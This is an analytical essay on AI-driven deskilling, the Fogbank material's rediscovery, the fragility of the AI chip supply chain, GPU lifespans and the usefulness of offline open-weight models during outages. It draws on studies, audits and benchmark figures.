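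*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks for signs of the same change outside the laboratory. It finds that newer users practise in a different style from earlier ones, in a way consistent with working with AI. This comes from who has joined rather than from established users taking up AI. The paper doesn't claim to show that AI caused the difference.

### Many lost skills are no loss

People have long given up skills when machines did the work better, and they have usually been right to. Hardly anyone now needs to work out a square root by hand. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some of what looks like deskilling is "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to spot growths may spend more attention on seeing every part of the bowel and deciding how to act on the AI's findings. They compare this shift to those that came with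 calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the AI is missing or wrong.

There is a good argument against treating every lost skill as damage. If a doctor with AI finds more cancers than a doctor alone, insisting on unaided work would lead to deaths every year to protect against an outage that may never come. Even a small improvement in detection, spread over millions of examinations, could prevent more deaths than a month-long outage would cause.

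But calculators are a poor comparison for AI in that no single fault would stop them all on the same day. Forgetting how to work out a square root by hand is therefore much safer than forgetting how to do work that a thousand hospitals give to one AI model.

The other half of the reply is that trained people relearn quickly. Hermann Ebbinghaus first measured this in 1885, using himself as the subject. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, waited, and timed how long he took to learn them again. After a month he needed about a fifth less time than at first. The saving was modest, but he had learned the lists only briefly. Someone relearning a skill they had used for twenty years should save a much larger share of the time.

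Relearning matters because the loss can be large. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of 53 studies of skills that people had stopped practising. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer to roughly the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones, which is consistent with Casner's simulator study. Many of the studies involved people who had only recently learned a task, so experienced professionals would probably lose less.

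The Norwegian colonoscopy study is closer to the AI case. Its experienced doctors performed about as well after using AI as before, though they had used it for only months. Irish hospital staff also got a paper system working again within weeks, with help from older colleagues who remembered it. On this evidence, a profession full of people who once did the work unaided could probably do so again within weeks or months, with more mistakes at first.

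None of this applies to people who never learned the skill. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees needed 325 colonoscopies to reach adequate adenoma detection in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten a week, 539 colonoscopies would take about a year. Trainees also need patients to practise on and experienced doctors to supervise them, and during an outage those doctors would be busy treating patients.

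### A profession after ten years of AI

Nobody has measured what happens to a whole profession after a decade of AI, because no profession has used modern AI for that long. The colonoscopy studies tested doctors who had already learned to work without it, and Shen and Tamkin tested a single session of learning. Neither situation is close to that of a hospital where even the senior doctors have never worked without AI.

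There is even less evidence on the loss of teachers and training posts. Rudis lists companies that cited AI when they cut staff, including CrowdStrike, which cut 500 jobs, about 5% of its workforce. Its chief executive wrote that AI "flattens our hiring curve". Rudis also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. CrowdStrike's statement is an employer's explanation of its own job cuts, and Amodei's is a forecast. Neither measures how many people each year still learn to do the work without AI, which is the number that matters for recovery.

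Hospitals could collect better evidence at little expense. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular periods with the AI switched off. If hospitals chose those periods at random and recorded whether each doctor trained before or after AI arrived, they could compare doctors whose skills faded with doctors who never learned them. This comparison needs doctors who trained without AI, and there will be fewer of them every year. Hospitals would also sometimes have to keep the AI off for weeks at a time to see how quickly doctors recover their skills.

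## Rebuilding what nobody remembers how to make: the Fogbank material and AI chips

The United States stopped making Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads, around 1990. In 2000 it decided it needed more, but hardly anyone was left to teach the manufacturing process. It had to relearn the process, and succeeded in 2008.

Replacing the chips that run AI models would be much harder for a region cut off from the rest of the world, because making them takes many companies in several countries. The region would have to rely on the chips it already had while it relearned how to make more. Failure data from large computing clusters suggest that half of those chips might last between seven and twenty years.

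### A plant dismantled, then needed again

The fullest public account of the delay is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, knew from the start that Fogbank was one of the biggest risks in its programme to extend the life of the W76 warhead. The government had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The only original facility that remained was a small pilot plant for making test quantities.

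NNSA therefore planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, and to experiment in the pilot plant and consider an easier substitute in the meantime. But the new plant opened about a year late, partly because nobody had built a manufacturing plant at the site for 30 years, and partly because NNSA and its contractor disagreed about which safety rules applied. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 for lack of money and resumed in 2004. NNSA dropped the substitute because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, although its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming "we did it before so we can do it again".

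In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort across its laboratories and factories failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the cost at $69 million: $22 million on the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, which NNSA had revived, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly so its technicians would keep their skills. (Some accounts give $92 million, which seems to count the substitute twice.) The Navy fell back on its existing warheads, replacing ageing parts.

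GAO blames management for much of this, and points out that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matches the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) says NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, about two years after the plant opened, so NNSA's estimate of how long relearning would take was about right. In another post, the centre argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the loss of trained staff. It was arguing against politicians who used Fogbank to support building new weapons, but the dates partly support its claim. An earlier start would probably have kept the programme on schedule, though NNSA would still have needed the two years.

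### Too pure to work

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes Los Alamos National Laboratory's own 2009 account. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so engineers reconstructed the process from historical records. They also had to build the new plant to modern health and safety standards. They followed the old process as well as they could, but the product still wasn't good enough.

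The new Fogbank was worse because the new purification removed too much of an impurity. The original purification had left some of it behind, which slightly changed the material's structure, and a later step relied on that change. Nobody had ever documented, tested or controlled the impurity. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of it the process needed, added it in a separate step and monitored it.

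NNSA denied in its FAQ that it had forgotten the recipe, but admitted that retirements had made the work harder. It was defending itself against criticism, but the denial could be literally true. NNSA had a recipe, but the recipe left out something important because the people who wrote it didn't know it mattered.

### What records leave out

Tacit knowledge is know-how that skilled people use but written records do not capture. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) studied its role in weapons laboratories in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition, knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Their example is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but hardly anyone can explain.

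Fogbank is only partly an example of tacit knowledge, though it is often used as one. The retired staff surely took some know-how with them, but even they probably didn't know what the impurity did. The new team's failures resembled some that the original scientists had recorded, and if those scientists had known the cause, they would presumably have written it down. Bringing back every veteran might therefore not have solved the problem.

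Interviews and films can record some of what experienced workers know, and an apprentice can learn more by working beside them. But if a process depends on a property of the equipment or ingredients that nobody has noticed, the only sure way to preserve it is to keep the plant running. Intel has long used a method called "Copy Exactly!" to deal with the same problem in chip factories. When it moves a process to a new factory, its engineers copy everything that might affect the result, even the length of pipes, because they can't be sure which details matter.

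### Can a technology be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that a technology can be partly "uninvented" if it depends on tacit knowledge and everyone who has that knowledge dies without training a successor. The textbooks would survive, but anyone who wanted the technology back would have to repeat something like the original invention.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article from the same year, summarises MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the first American bomb. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although several British scientists had worked on the American project. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American designers and found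 that the United States had at most a few dozen with full experience. These designers thought computer programs could not replace their judgement.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the country also had to produce plutonium after a ruinous war. The four years it took therefore reflect the state of its industry as well as its lack of know-how. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and make only a qualified claim, accepting that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

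Fogbank supports the idea of uninvention as a long delay, but not as a permanent loss, because the United States managed to make the material again. It had money, some records, a pilot plant and a few people who had worked on the original, and it could call on several national laboratories and private companies. Waiting also helped, because its computer simulations weren't good enough in 2000 to show whether a substitute would work, but by 2007 they had improved enough to make one worth developing. After a collapse of AI and the industries around it, engineers' tools would probably get worse each year.

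The country had also lost only one process and kept nearly all of the surrounding industry. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) describes a weapons industry as a network of materials, skills and institutions, and treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling it. Losing the whole network would be much worse than losing one process. Suppose an industry has to recover 20 lost processes, and each takes two years. It could finish in about two years if it had enough experts to work on all of them at once, but a single team working on them in turn would need 40 years.

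### From a chip design to a working accelerator

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI models need, joined to very fast memory. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. To make one, a factory projects the design through a patterned plate, called a mask, onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer. It repeats this for each layer, adding and removing material in between.

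| Step | What it involves | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Laying out tens of billions of transistors with specialised software | Nvidia, AMD, Google and others, mostly with software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Materials | Making pure wafers, light-sensitive chemicals and blank masks | Five companies for most wafers, and two in Japan, Hoya and AGC, for nearly all of the most advanced blank masks |
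| Lithography machines | Building the machines that project the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | Only ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German |
| Fabrication | Taking each wafer through many hundreds of operations over several months | TSMC of Taiwan for nearly all leading AI processors, with Samsung and Intel its closest rivals |
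| Memory | Stacking memory chips so they can exchange data quickly with the processor | SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States |
| Packaging | Joining processor and memory on one base | Mostly TSMC, with an insulating film that comes almost entirely from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company |
| Server assembly | Adding power supplies, cooling and network connections | Many companies |

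The lithography machine is probably the hardest of these to replace. Its light source fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into plasma that emits EUV light. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines for large-scale production until around 2019, even in peacetime, with plenty of money and every supplier still in business.

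### Why one region could not make its own

A region has to complete all seven steps to produce even one accelerator. Taiwan has the factories but needs Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The Netherlands can assemble lithography machines only with German mirrors and lasers, and it has no factory for advanced processors. The United States has the designers, the design software and some advanced factories, but it imports its EUV machines and many of its materials. Existing factories could run on stored supplies for a while, but their machines need constant maintenance, and eventually one would need a part that nobody in the region could make.

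In common-cause analysis terms, TSMC and ASML are coupling factors for almost the whole AI industry. Competing AI companies can buy chips from competing designers and still depend on the same TSMC factory in Taiwan, which depends on ASML's Dutch machines.

Tacit knowledge makes the steps harder to copy. In 2023 TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers skilled enough to install the equipment. It brought in experienced technicians from Taiwan. TSMC had its own designs and records and ample money, but it still needed people who had done the job before. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, which generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Like the Soviet bomb project, this suggests that a determined state can copy a difficult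 technology, but needs years even with a working example and experienced people.

For a cut-off region, making older chips would be much more realistic than rebuilding the whole modern industry. Nvidia's largest chip of 2015 had 8 billion transistors, a tenth as many as its H100 of 2022, but it did not need EUV light, stacked memory or advanced packaging, which are three of the tightest bottlenecks in the table. Factories in Europe, the United States and several Asian countries can make chips of roughly that generation, and China's chipmakers have gone further by producing AI processors with older lithography machines. Older chips would run smaller models, more slowly and with more electricity. Making them would still require imported machines and chemicals, though from more suppliers, and engineers would need time to adapt old designs.

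### How long the existing chips would last

Nobody has tested how long a stock of AI chips lasts without replacements, but companies that train large models record what interrupts the training. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 models, Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 unexpected interruptions, and faults in GPU memory caused another 72. At that rate, the number of faults in a year would equal about 9% of the number of GPUs.

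If every fault were permanent and the rate never changed, the fraction of GPUs still working after *t* years would be

0.91ᵗ

This falls to a half after a little over seven years and to about a quarter after 15.

Newer data from Meta suggest a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3 by the same calculation. Faults in GPUs or their memory caused 205 of the 678 interruptions listed. If each server has eight GPUs, as is usual, about 3% of GPUs would have such a fault each year. At that rate, half of them would last more than 20 years.

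However, another figure in the same paper fits the old rate better. Salpekar and colleagues report that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. That is 80 a day, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers, nearly three times the rate in the smaller job. If GPUs and their memory caused the same share of failures as in the smaller job, the yearly rate would again be about 9%. They don't give the causes at that scale, and many of the extra failures could have come from the network.

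*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI services running through hardware faults, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. If IBM was counting servers with eight GPUs each, and each failure was the loss of one GPU, 3–7.5% of the GPUs would fail each year. But if nobody could repair a failed server or reuse its parts, half the servers would be gone in one to three years.

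### Too pessimistic or too optimistic?

The main reason to expect the chips to last longer is that most of these figures count interruptions, and some interrupted GPUs work again after a restart. A bad machine can also cause several interruptions before anyone removes it. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers.

Training is also unusually sensitive to faults, because in most large jobs one failed GPU stops all the others. At 100,000 GPUs, restarting takes about 10 minutes of every 18, which leaves only 44% of the time for useful training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups and letting the healthy groups continue. People who only wanted to run a finished model could use far fewer GPUs at a time, so a fault would stop much less work. They could also run the chips slower and cooler, which should help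 the chips last.

Technicians could repair some servers with parts from dead ones. NNSA similarly reused material from retired bombs when it failed to produce a substitute for a material in another weapon, the B61 bomb. At a GPU failure rate of 9% a year, more than half of all eight-GPU servers would have at least one faulty GPU within a year. Without salvage, if each fault put the whole server out of use, the number of working servers would shrink far faster than the GPUs failed.

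However, the estimate of seven years assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones. Repeated heating and cooling slowly damage the connections inside electronics, so the failure rate will probably rise with age. The GPUs in Meta's data were quite new, and nobody has yet run chips of this kind at full power for as long as 20 years. An unreliable power supply or poor cooling after a disaster would shorten their lives further.

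GPUs also need other equipment that can fail. In the newer Meta data, some storage drives stopped accepting new data because of a serious bug in their built-in software. This is a common-cause failure, and a region without the drives' manufacturer might have nobody who could fix the bug. Power supplies, fans and network switches wear out too, though more factories can make them.

*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large American research computer. On Delta, GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, whereas memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's newer data. The two systems used different mixes of chips, and an error doesn't always interrupt a job, so both results may be right. Cui also estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% spare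 capacity to cover for machines temporarily put out of action by GPU failures, so a region would have somewhat less computing power than its count of surviving chips suggested.

Some failing chips keep running and give wrong results. In one case at Meta, a faulty server corrupted 32 of a model's 2 trillion parameters. Engineers found it by working out which server held those parameters, and investigations of this kind took several hours to several days. Meta also wrote a program that runs identical calculations on many servers and looks for any whose results differ. People in a region that had lost its experienced engineers might keep using failing chips without knowing it.

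The stock of GPUs would probably shrink gradually over many years rather than fail within months, as long as people had electricity, spare parts and models they could run locally. If rebuilding a chip industry took ten years, about 39% of the GPUs would still work at the end if 9% were lost each year, and about 74% if 3% were lost. The region might not need that many. If hospitals, power companies and other essential users could manage with a tenth of the original chips, the stock would last about 24 years at the 9% rate.

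## What offline models could restore

The programmer Simon Willison keeps a couple of open-weight models on a USB stick in case civilisation collapses. Willison (2025), in *How to run an LLM on your laptop*, calls this his dystopian backup plan and describes the stick as "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia". Project NOMAD, a more practical alternative, is free software that fills an ordinary computer with Wikipedia, textbooks, medical references, repair guides and street maps, and can add an AI model that runs on the same machine. Anyone on the local network can use it from a phone or laptop.

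The usefulness of such a copy would depend on what else has failed. If people have lost only the network or the AI provider, their computers still work, and a smaller model only has to be good enough for the job. If electricity comes and goes, every answer uses energy that someone may need for a fridge or a radio. If nobody can buy new hardware, the machines will wear out, though failure rates in large clusters suggest that half of today's AI chips could last between seven and twenty years.

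### What fits on what

A model has to fit in a computer's memory to run at a useful speed. Developers usually store each parameter as a 16-bit number, which takes two bytes, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB. Quantization stores the numbers less precisely. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the same model takes

30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB

Real files are somewhat larger, because the software keeps some parameters at higher precision. Willison, in *166 posts tagged “local-llms”*, gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters and shrinks from 55.6 GB to 16.8 GB, or about 5 bits per parameter. That fits in a laptop with 32 GB of memory and leaves room for other programs. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB, far more than an ordinary computer has. A server with eight 80 GB AI chips could hold it, but such a server can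 draw around 10 kilowatts.

Speed depends mostly on how fast the computer can read its memory. A model writes one token at a time, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. For each one, the processor has to read every parameter it uses, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

If a laptop can read 100 GB a second and has to read all 15 GB of the model for each token, it can produce at most about 7 tokens a second, slightly faster than most people read. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a 30-billion-parameter model uses 3 billion at a time, the laptop reads 1.5 GB per token and the limit rises to about 67 tokens a second. The whole model still has to fit in memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

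Measured speeds are consistent with this. The first three rows below come from Project NOMAD's *Recommended Hardware*, which draws on users' benchmark results. The project earns a commission on some of the machines it recommends. The last two rows come from Willison's own tests.

| Machine | Parameters in the model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Refurbished office PC, $150–300 | 1–3 billion | 5–20 |
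| Mini PC, $500–800 | 8 billion | 12–17 |
| Desktop with a 12 GB graphics card, over $1,000 | 8 billion | About 65 |
| Willison's computer | 27 billion, all used for each token | About 25 |
| Willison's computer | 35 billion, mixture of experts | 103 |

Willison's machine has 128 GB of memory and must read more than 400 GB a second to generate 25 tokens a second with the 27-billion-parameter model. Few people own a computer like this. His larger model ran four times as fast as the smaller one because it used fewer parameters at a time.

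Phones can run models too. Willison found a 2.54 GB model from Google fast and useful on an iPhone. The journalist who interviewed him about the USB stick tried an older, smaller model on an iPhone 12, and it constantly made things up.

### A day's work from one solar panel

A 100 W solar panel supplies 400 watt-hours on a day with four hours of full sun. A 60 W laptop could run on that for 6.7 hours, or somewhat less after losses in the battery and charger. In that time, a model running at 7 tokens a second could generate about 160,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel.

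But recent models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B*, a benchmarking company's profile of a newer Qwen model, reports that the model averaged 28.8 minutes per test task at 64 tokens a second. If it spent nearly all of that time writing, each task took about 110,000 tokens. A laptop writing 6 tokens a second would need about five hours to write that many, so the solar panel could power one such task a day.

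Users can save power by turning off a model's reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that without reasoning, an earlier Qwen model of the same size used a quarter as many tokens and scored 37 instead of 42 on the company's index of general ability. That is worthwhile for someone short of electricity, but performance can drop much more on particular tasks. Willison had Qwen 3.8 27B add pairs of numbers with up to 13 digits and write the answers in words. It got 24% of 5,070 sums right without reasoning and 99% of 169 sums right with it. When power is limited, a pocket calculator would be a safer way to work out something like a drug dose.

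Faster hardware would use up the panel's daily output sooner. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, can draw 575 W, which would use it up in about 40 minutes. Running a 10-kilowatt server day and night would take 600 such panels. Reading stored documents takes much less power. A Raspberry Pi, a very small computer that can hold an offline library, uses 5–15 W, according to otterdays' personal web page *Offline survival*. The panel's daily output could run it for a day or more.

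A few laptops running offline models would add little to the load on a hospital's working generator. Electricity is a serious limit mainly for households and for anyone who wants to run the largest models.

### How far behind the best models?

The best AI models are closed, meaning only their developers, or companies they choose, can run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one capability score. It estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones since January. The average gap on this score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

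*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattack skills as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI tested only these skills and cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October 2026, which puts open models six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

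These tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, compared with private tests. It also suggests that the private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside companies, which may not run them well. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

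Even with a gap of eight months, a hospital would have a model close to the best anyone had a year earlier, but it would have to own the machines to run it. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and needs about 380 GB at 4 bits, while DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion and needs about 850 GB. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says that few teams could run it themselves and that the downloadable version lacks some of the abilities of the one Alibaba hosts.

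A laptop can hold only a model a small fraction of the size of such a model, but the loss of ability seems to be much smaller than the difference in size. In Epoch AI's table, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, while a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, which would fit on a good laptop, scores 144.9. This gap of about 7 points adds to the 8 points between open and closed models, though the margins of error for the Kimi and Qwen scores overlap. The Qwen model, released in February 2026, scored slightly below o3, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier.

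The difference looked smaller still in August. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, points out that this was only one point below GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 28 and 63 times as large. GLM-5.3, released the same month, scored 60. (Artificial Analysis now lists the Qwen model at 20, apparently on a later version of the index, so the two scores aren't comparable.)

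A laptop user probably wouldn't get all of that ability. The high score required long reasoning, which takes hours on a slow machine, and quantization can make a model somewhat worse. A copy of an Epoch AI post on Longterm Wiki warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so their real lag may be longer. Small models also have less room to store facts, and without a web connection to make up for this, they can look up only what somebody has saved.

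Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimated that the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card were a year or less behind frontier models. That still seems a reasonable estimate for reasoning and programming on a good laptop. The gap is probably larger for recalling obscure facts.

### A model or an encyclopedia?

The text of English Wikipedia, without pictures, takes about as much space as one of these models. In a comparison by Evan Hahn that Willison cites, the text is 13.82 GB and Mistral Small 3.2 is 15 GB. With pictures, Wikipedia is about 100 GB. Most people have room for both the text and a model. Project NOMAD fitted a small version of Wikipedia, other reference works, maps of one region and two models into less than 30 GB.

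An encyclopedia gives every reader the same text, usually with its sources. But readers have to find the right article and understand it, and Wikipedia deliberately leaves out most step-by-step instructions, so someone repairing a pump or treating a burn needs a manual. A model can answer the question as the person phrases it, explain a difficult word, translate the answer or respond to a follow-up. It can also invent a step that looks just like the others.

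Tulane University's *AI for the End of the Internet*, written by a former paramedic who teaches emergency management, argues for carrying an offline model in an emergency bag. One of its examples is asking the model how to purify water with charcoal, sand and a plastic bottle. A home-made filter can make water clear, but it doesn't reliably remove bacteria and viruses, so the water still needs to be boiled or disinfected. A good handbook includes that warning with the instructions, but a model may leave it out, and a reader who needed the instructions probably wouldn't notice.

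Kits such as Project NOMAD can combine a model with stored documents. The method is called retrieval-augmented generation:

1. The software divides the documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, the software converts that too and finds the passages with the closest numbers.
3. It adds those passages to the question, and the model writes an answer based on them.

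Hoangyell's *Project N.O.M.A.D*, a blog post about the kit, explains that users can add their own PDFs in this way. A water company could include its pump manuals, for example.

In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2023), Alex Mallen, Akari Asai and colleagues compared models with and without access to stored text, using about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure. Models working from memory did badly on obscure subjects, and making them larger helped mainly with famous ones. A small model given passages from Wikipedia could beat a much larger one without them on the most obscure subjects. On famous subjects, the passages sometimes misled large models. The models are now old, but the result is encouraging for a laptop user, since documents can supply some of the facts that a small model lacks.

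*Feasibility Evaluation of Secure Offline Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, tested the method on an office laptop and a more powerful workstation, neither with a graphics card. The researchers loaded a 1,389-page textbook on project management and asked four small models ten questions, ten times each. All four did well on the five direct questions. On the other five, which required a chapter's title and a summary, the answers were often vague or incomplete, and some models declined to give a summary. In many of these cases, the software had found the wrong passages or none.

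The laptop took 88 seconds on average just to process a question and its passages, long enough that someone who knows how to use an index might have found the right page. The workstation took 23 seconds.

The researchers scored the answers with software that compares them with a reference text, and nobody read them all. They acknowledge that neither scoring method is good at catching negative statements. That weakness mattered little for project management, but in medicine the scoring would need to distinguish "give" from "do not give". They also didn't ask the models the same questions without the textbook, so the study can't show how much the textbook helped.

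A more useful experiment would ask people to repair a broken generator or complete a first-aid exercise, giving everyone a stored library and half of them an offline model as well. Until somebody runs it, a household preparing for an outage should probably save good manuals first, then add a model if it has the hardware to run one.

### Does advice become ability?

Some jobs, such as translating a letter or correcting a program, are nearly done once a model has produced its output, though somebody should check it. Willison quotes Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally. In June 2026 Gerganov said he had been using Qwen3.6-27B almost daily for small programming tasks. He called the tasks "nothing really impressive" but said the model was definitely helpful. He has an obvious interest in local models, but this is a modest claim.

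An engineer could use an offline model to interpret error logs while the company's network and login system were down, so the repair would not depend on the systems being repaired. The engineer would still have to judge whether any fix the model suggested was safe.

Physical work is harder to restore, because a person has to carry out the advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had help from AI models and the other had the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the set of tasks making up a complex biology procedure. The completion rate was 5.2% (about four people) in the AI group and 6.6% (about five) in the internet group.

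So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, though chance could explain the difference. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a moderate disadvantage to a large advantage.

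The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is a poor guide to how much the best models of late 2026 could help a novice. It is a better guide to offline models, because a good laptop in early 2026 could run models of roughly that standard. A bigger problem is that the comparison group had the internet, with its videos and forums, which people in an outage would have lost. An offline model might therefore help them a lot, even if it adds little for people who are online.

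Still, more than nine in ten people in each group failed, although they all had plenty of instructions. They probably lacked practice and the ability to tell when something was going wrong. An experienced colleague could have corrected them as they worked, using tacit knowledge that no model could have learned from books.

Models that can interpret photographs may be able to do a little of this. Epoch AI tested models on 60 photographs of people's progress through three IKEA furniture builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. A person repairing a pump could photograph each stage and ask a model whether it looked right. But IKEA furniture comes with a clear picture of the finished product, which few emergency repairs have.

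In a long outage, people would also need to relearn the work themselves, and how much they learned would depend partly on how they used the model. In the programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people who had AI write everything learned much less than people who asked it to explain. If a hospital's junior staff only follow the laptop's instructions, the hospital will depend on an ageing laptop instead of data centres.

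### Could local machines take over from data centres?

A small number of machines might be enough for ordinary questions. Suppose 500 hospital staff each ask 20 questions a day, and each answer takes 1,000 tokens. The hospital would need 10 million tokens a day, or about 350 a second over an eight-hour day. Six laptops that each produce 67 tokens a second could supply that if the questions arrived evenly. If every question took 110,000 tokens of reasoning, the hospital would need about 570 laptops.

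Matching a whole company's AI services would take many more laptops, but not an impossible number. Google said in October 2025 that its products were processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 500 million a second. At 67 tokens a second each, about 7.5 million laptops running day and night could match this. There are more than a billion personal computers in the world, but many don't have enough memory for a 30-billion-parameter model, and AI use has grown since Google gave that figure. On the other hand, 7.5 million may be too high for the October 2025 workload, because Google's total includes text that the models read, which computers can process faster than text they write.

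Data centres run models more efficiently than laptops because they serve many people at once. Once a chip has read some of a model's parameters, it can use them to calculate the next token for dozens of conversations before reading more. A laptop serving one person has to read all the parameters for each token. A hospital would therefore do better to buy one powerful shared server than to give everyone a laptop with its own model.

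AI agents would be much harder to replace, because a single task can use far more tokens than answering a question. AISI allowed its models up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at a simulated attack on a company's network. A laptop writing 67 tokens a second would need 17 days to produce that many. The real time would be shorter, because most of an agent's tokens are text that it reads, sometimes repeatedly, and a laptop reads faster than it writes. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.8 27B read 9.87 billion tokens and wrote 128 million. That much reading would still take a long time on a laptop that needs more than a minute to process one question and a few passages from a textbook.

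Local machines could probably answer most of the questions that people now type into chatbots, but less well. They couldn't replace large numbers of agents working around the clock. An organisation that had given most of its work to agents would have to decide which tasks to keep doing.

### What an offline copy cannot replace

An offline model has no information about events after its training. It can explain how floods spread, but it can't identify which roads are currently flooded. It also lacks current weather forecasts, drug recalls and figures for how much insulin the wholesaler has left. During an emergency, people may need this information more than general advice.

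People without internet or mobile phone service could use radios to reach an offline model. In Project NOMAD's *As seen on The Modern Rogue*, a demonstration from August 2026, a team in the field sent questions to a model this way. The same radios could carry reports of blocked roads back to base, but they are suited to short text messages and would be no use for sending medical scans.

Hosted AI services also connect to other software to search the web, read a user's email and change files in a company's online storage. A local model can search documents and run programs on its own computer, but it can't send an order to a supplier whose website is down.

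The data may also be out of reach, because hospitals and companies often keep their records with cloud providers, behind a login system that may have failed too. During the attack on Ireland's health service, radiotherapy staff didn't know which patients were in the middle of treatment. An offline model could have explained how to make up for a missed session, but it couldn't have supplied the list of patients. A hospital planning for an outage should keep a recent local copy of its most important records, which would be useful even without AI.

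### Copies have to exist beforehand

Project NOMAD has to be set up before the network fails, because its installer, the other software it needs, and its library, maps and models all come from the internet. The full Wikipedia alone would take about four and a half hours to download at 50 megabits a second, and much longer if worsening news led thousands of people to try at once.

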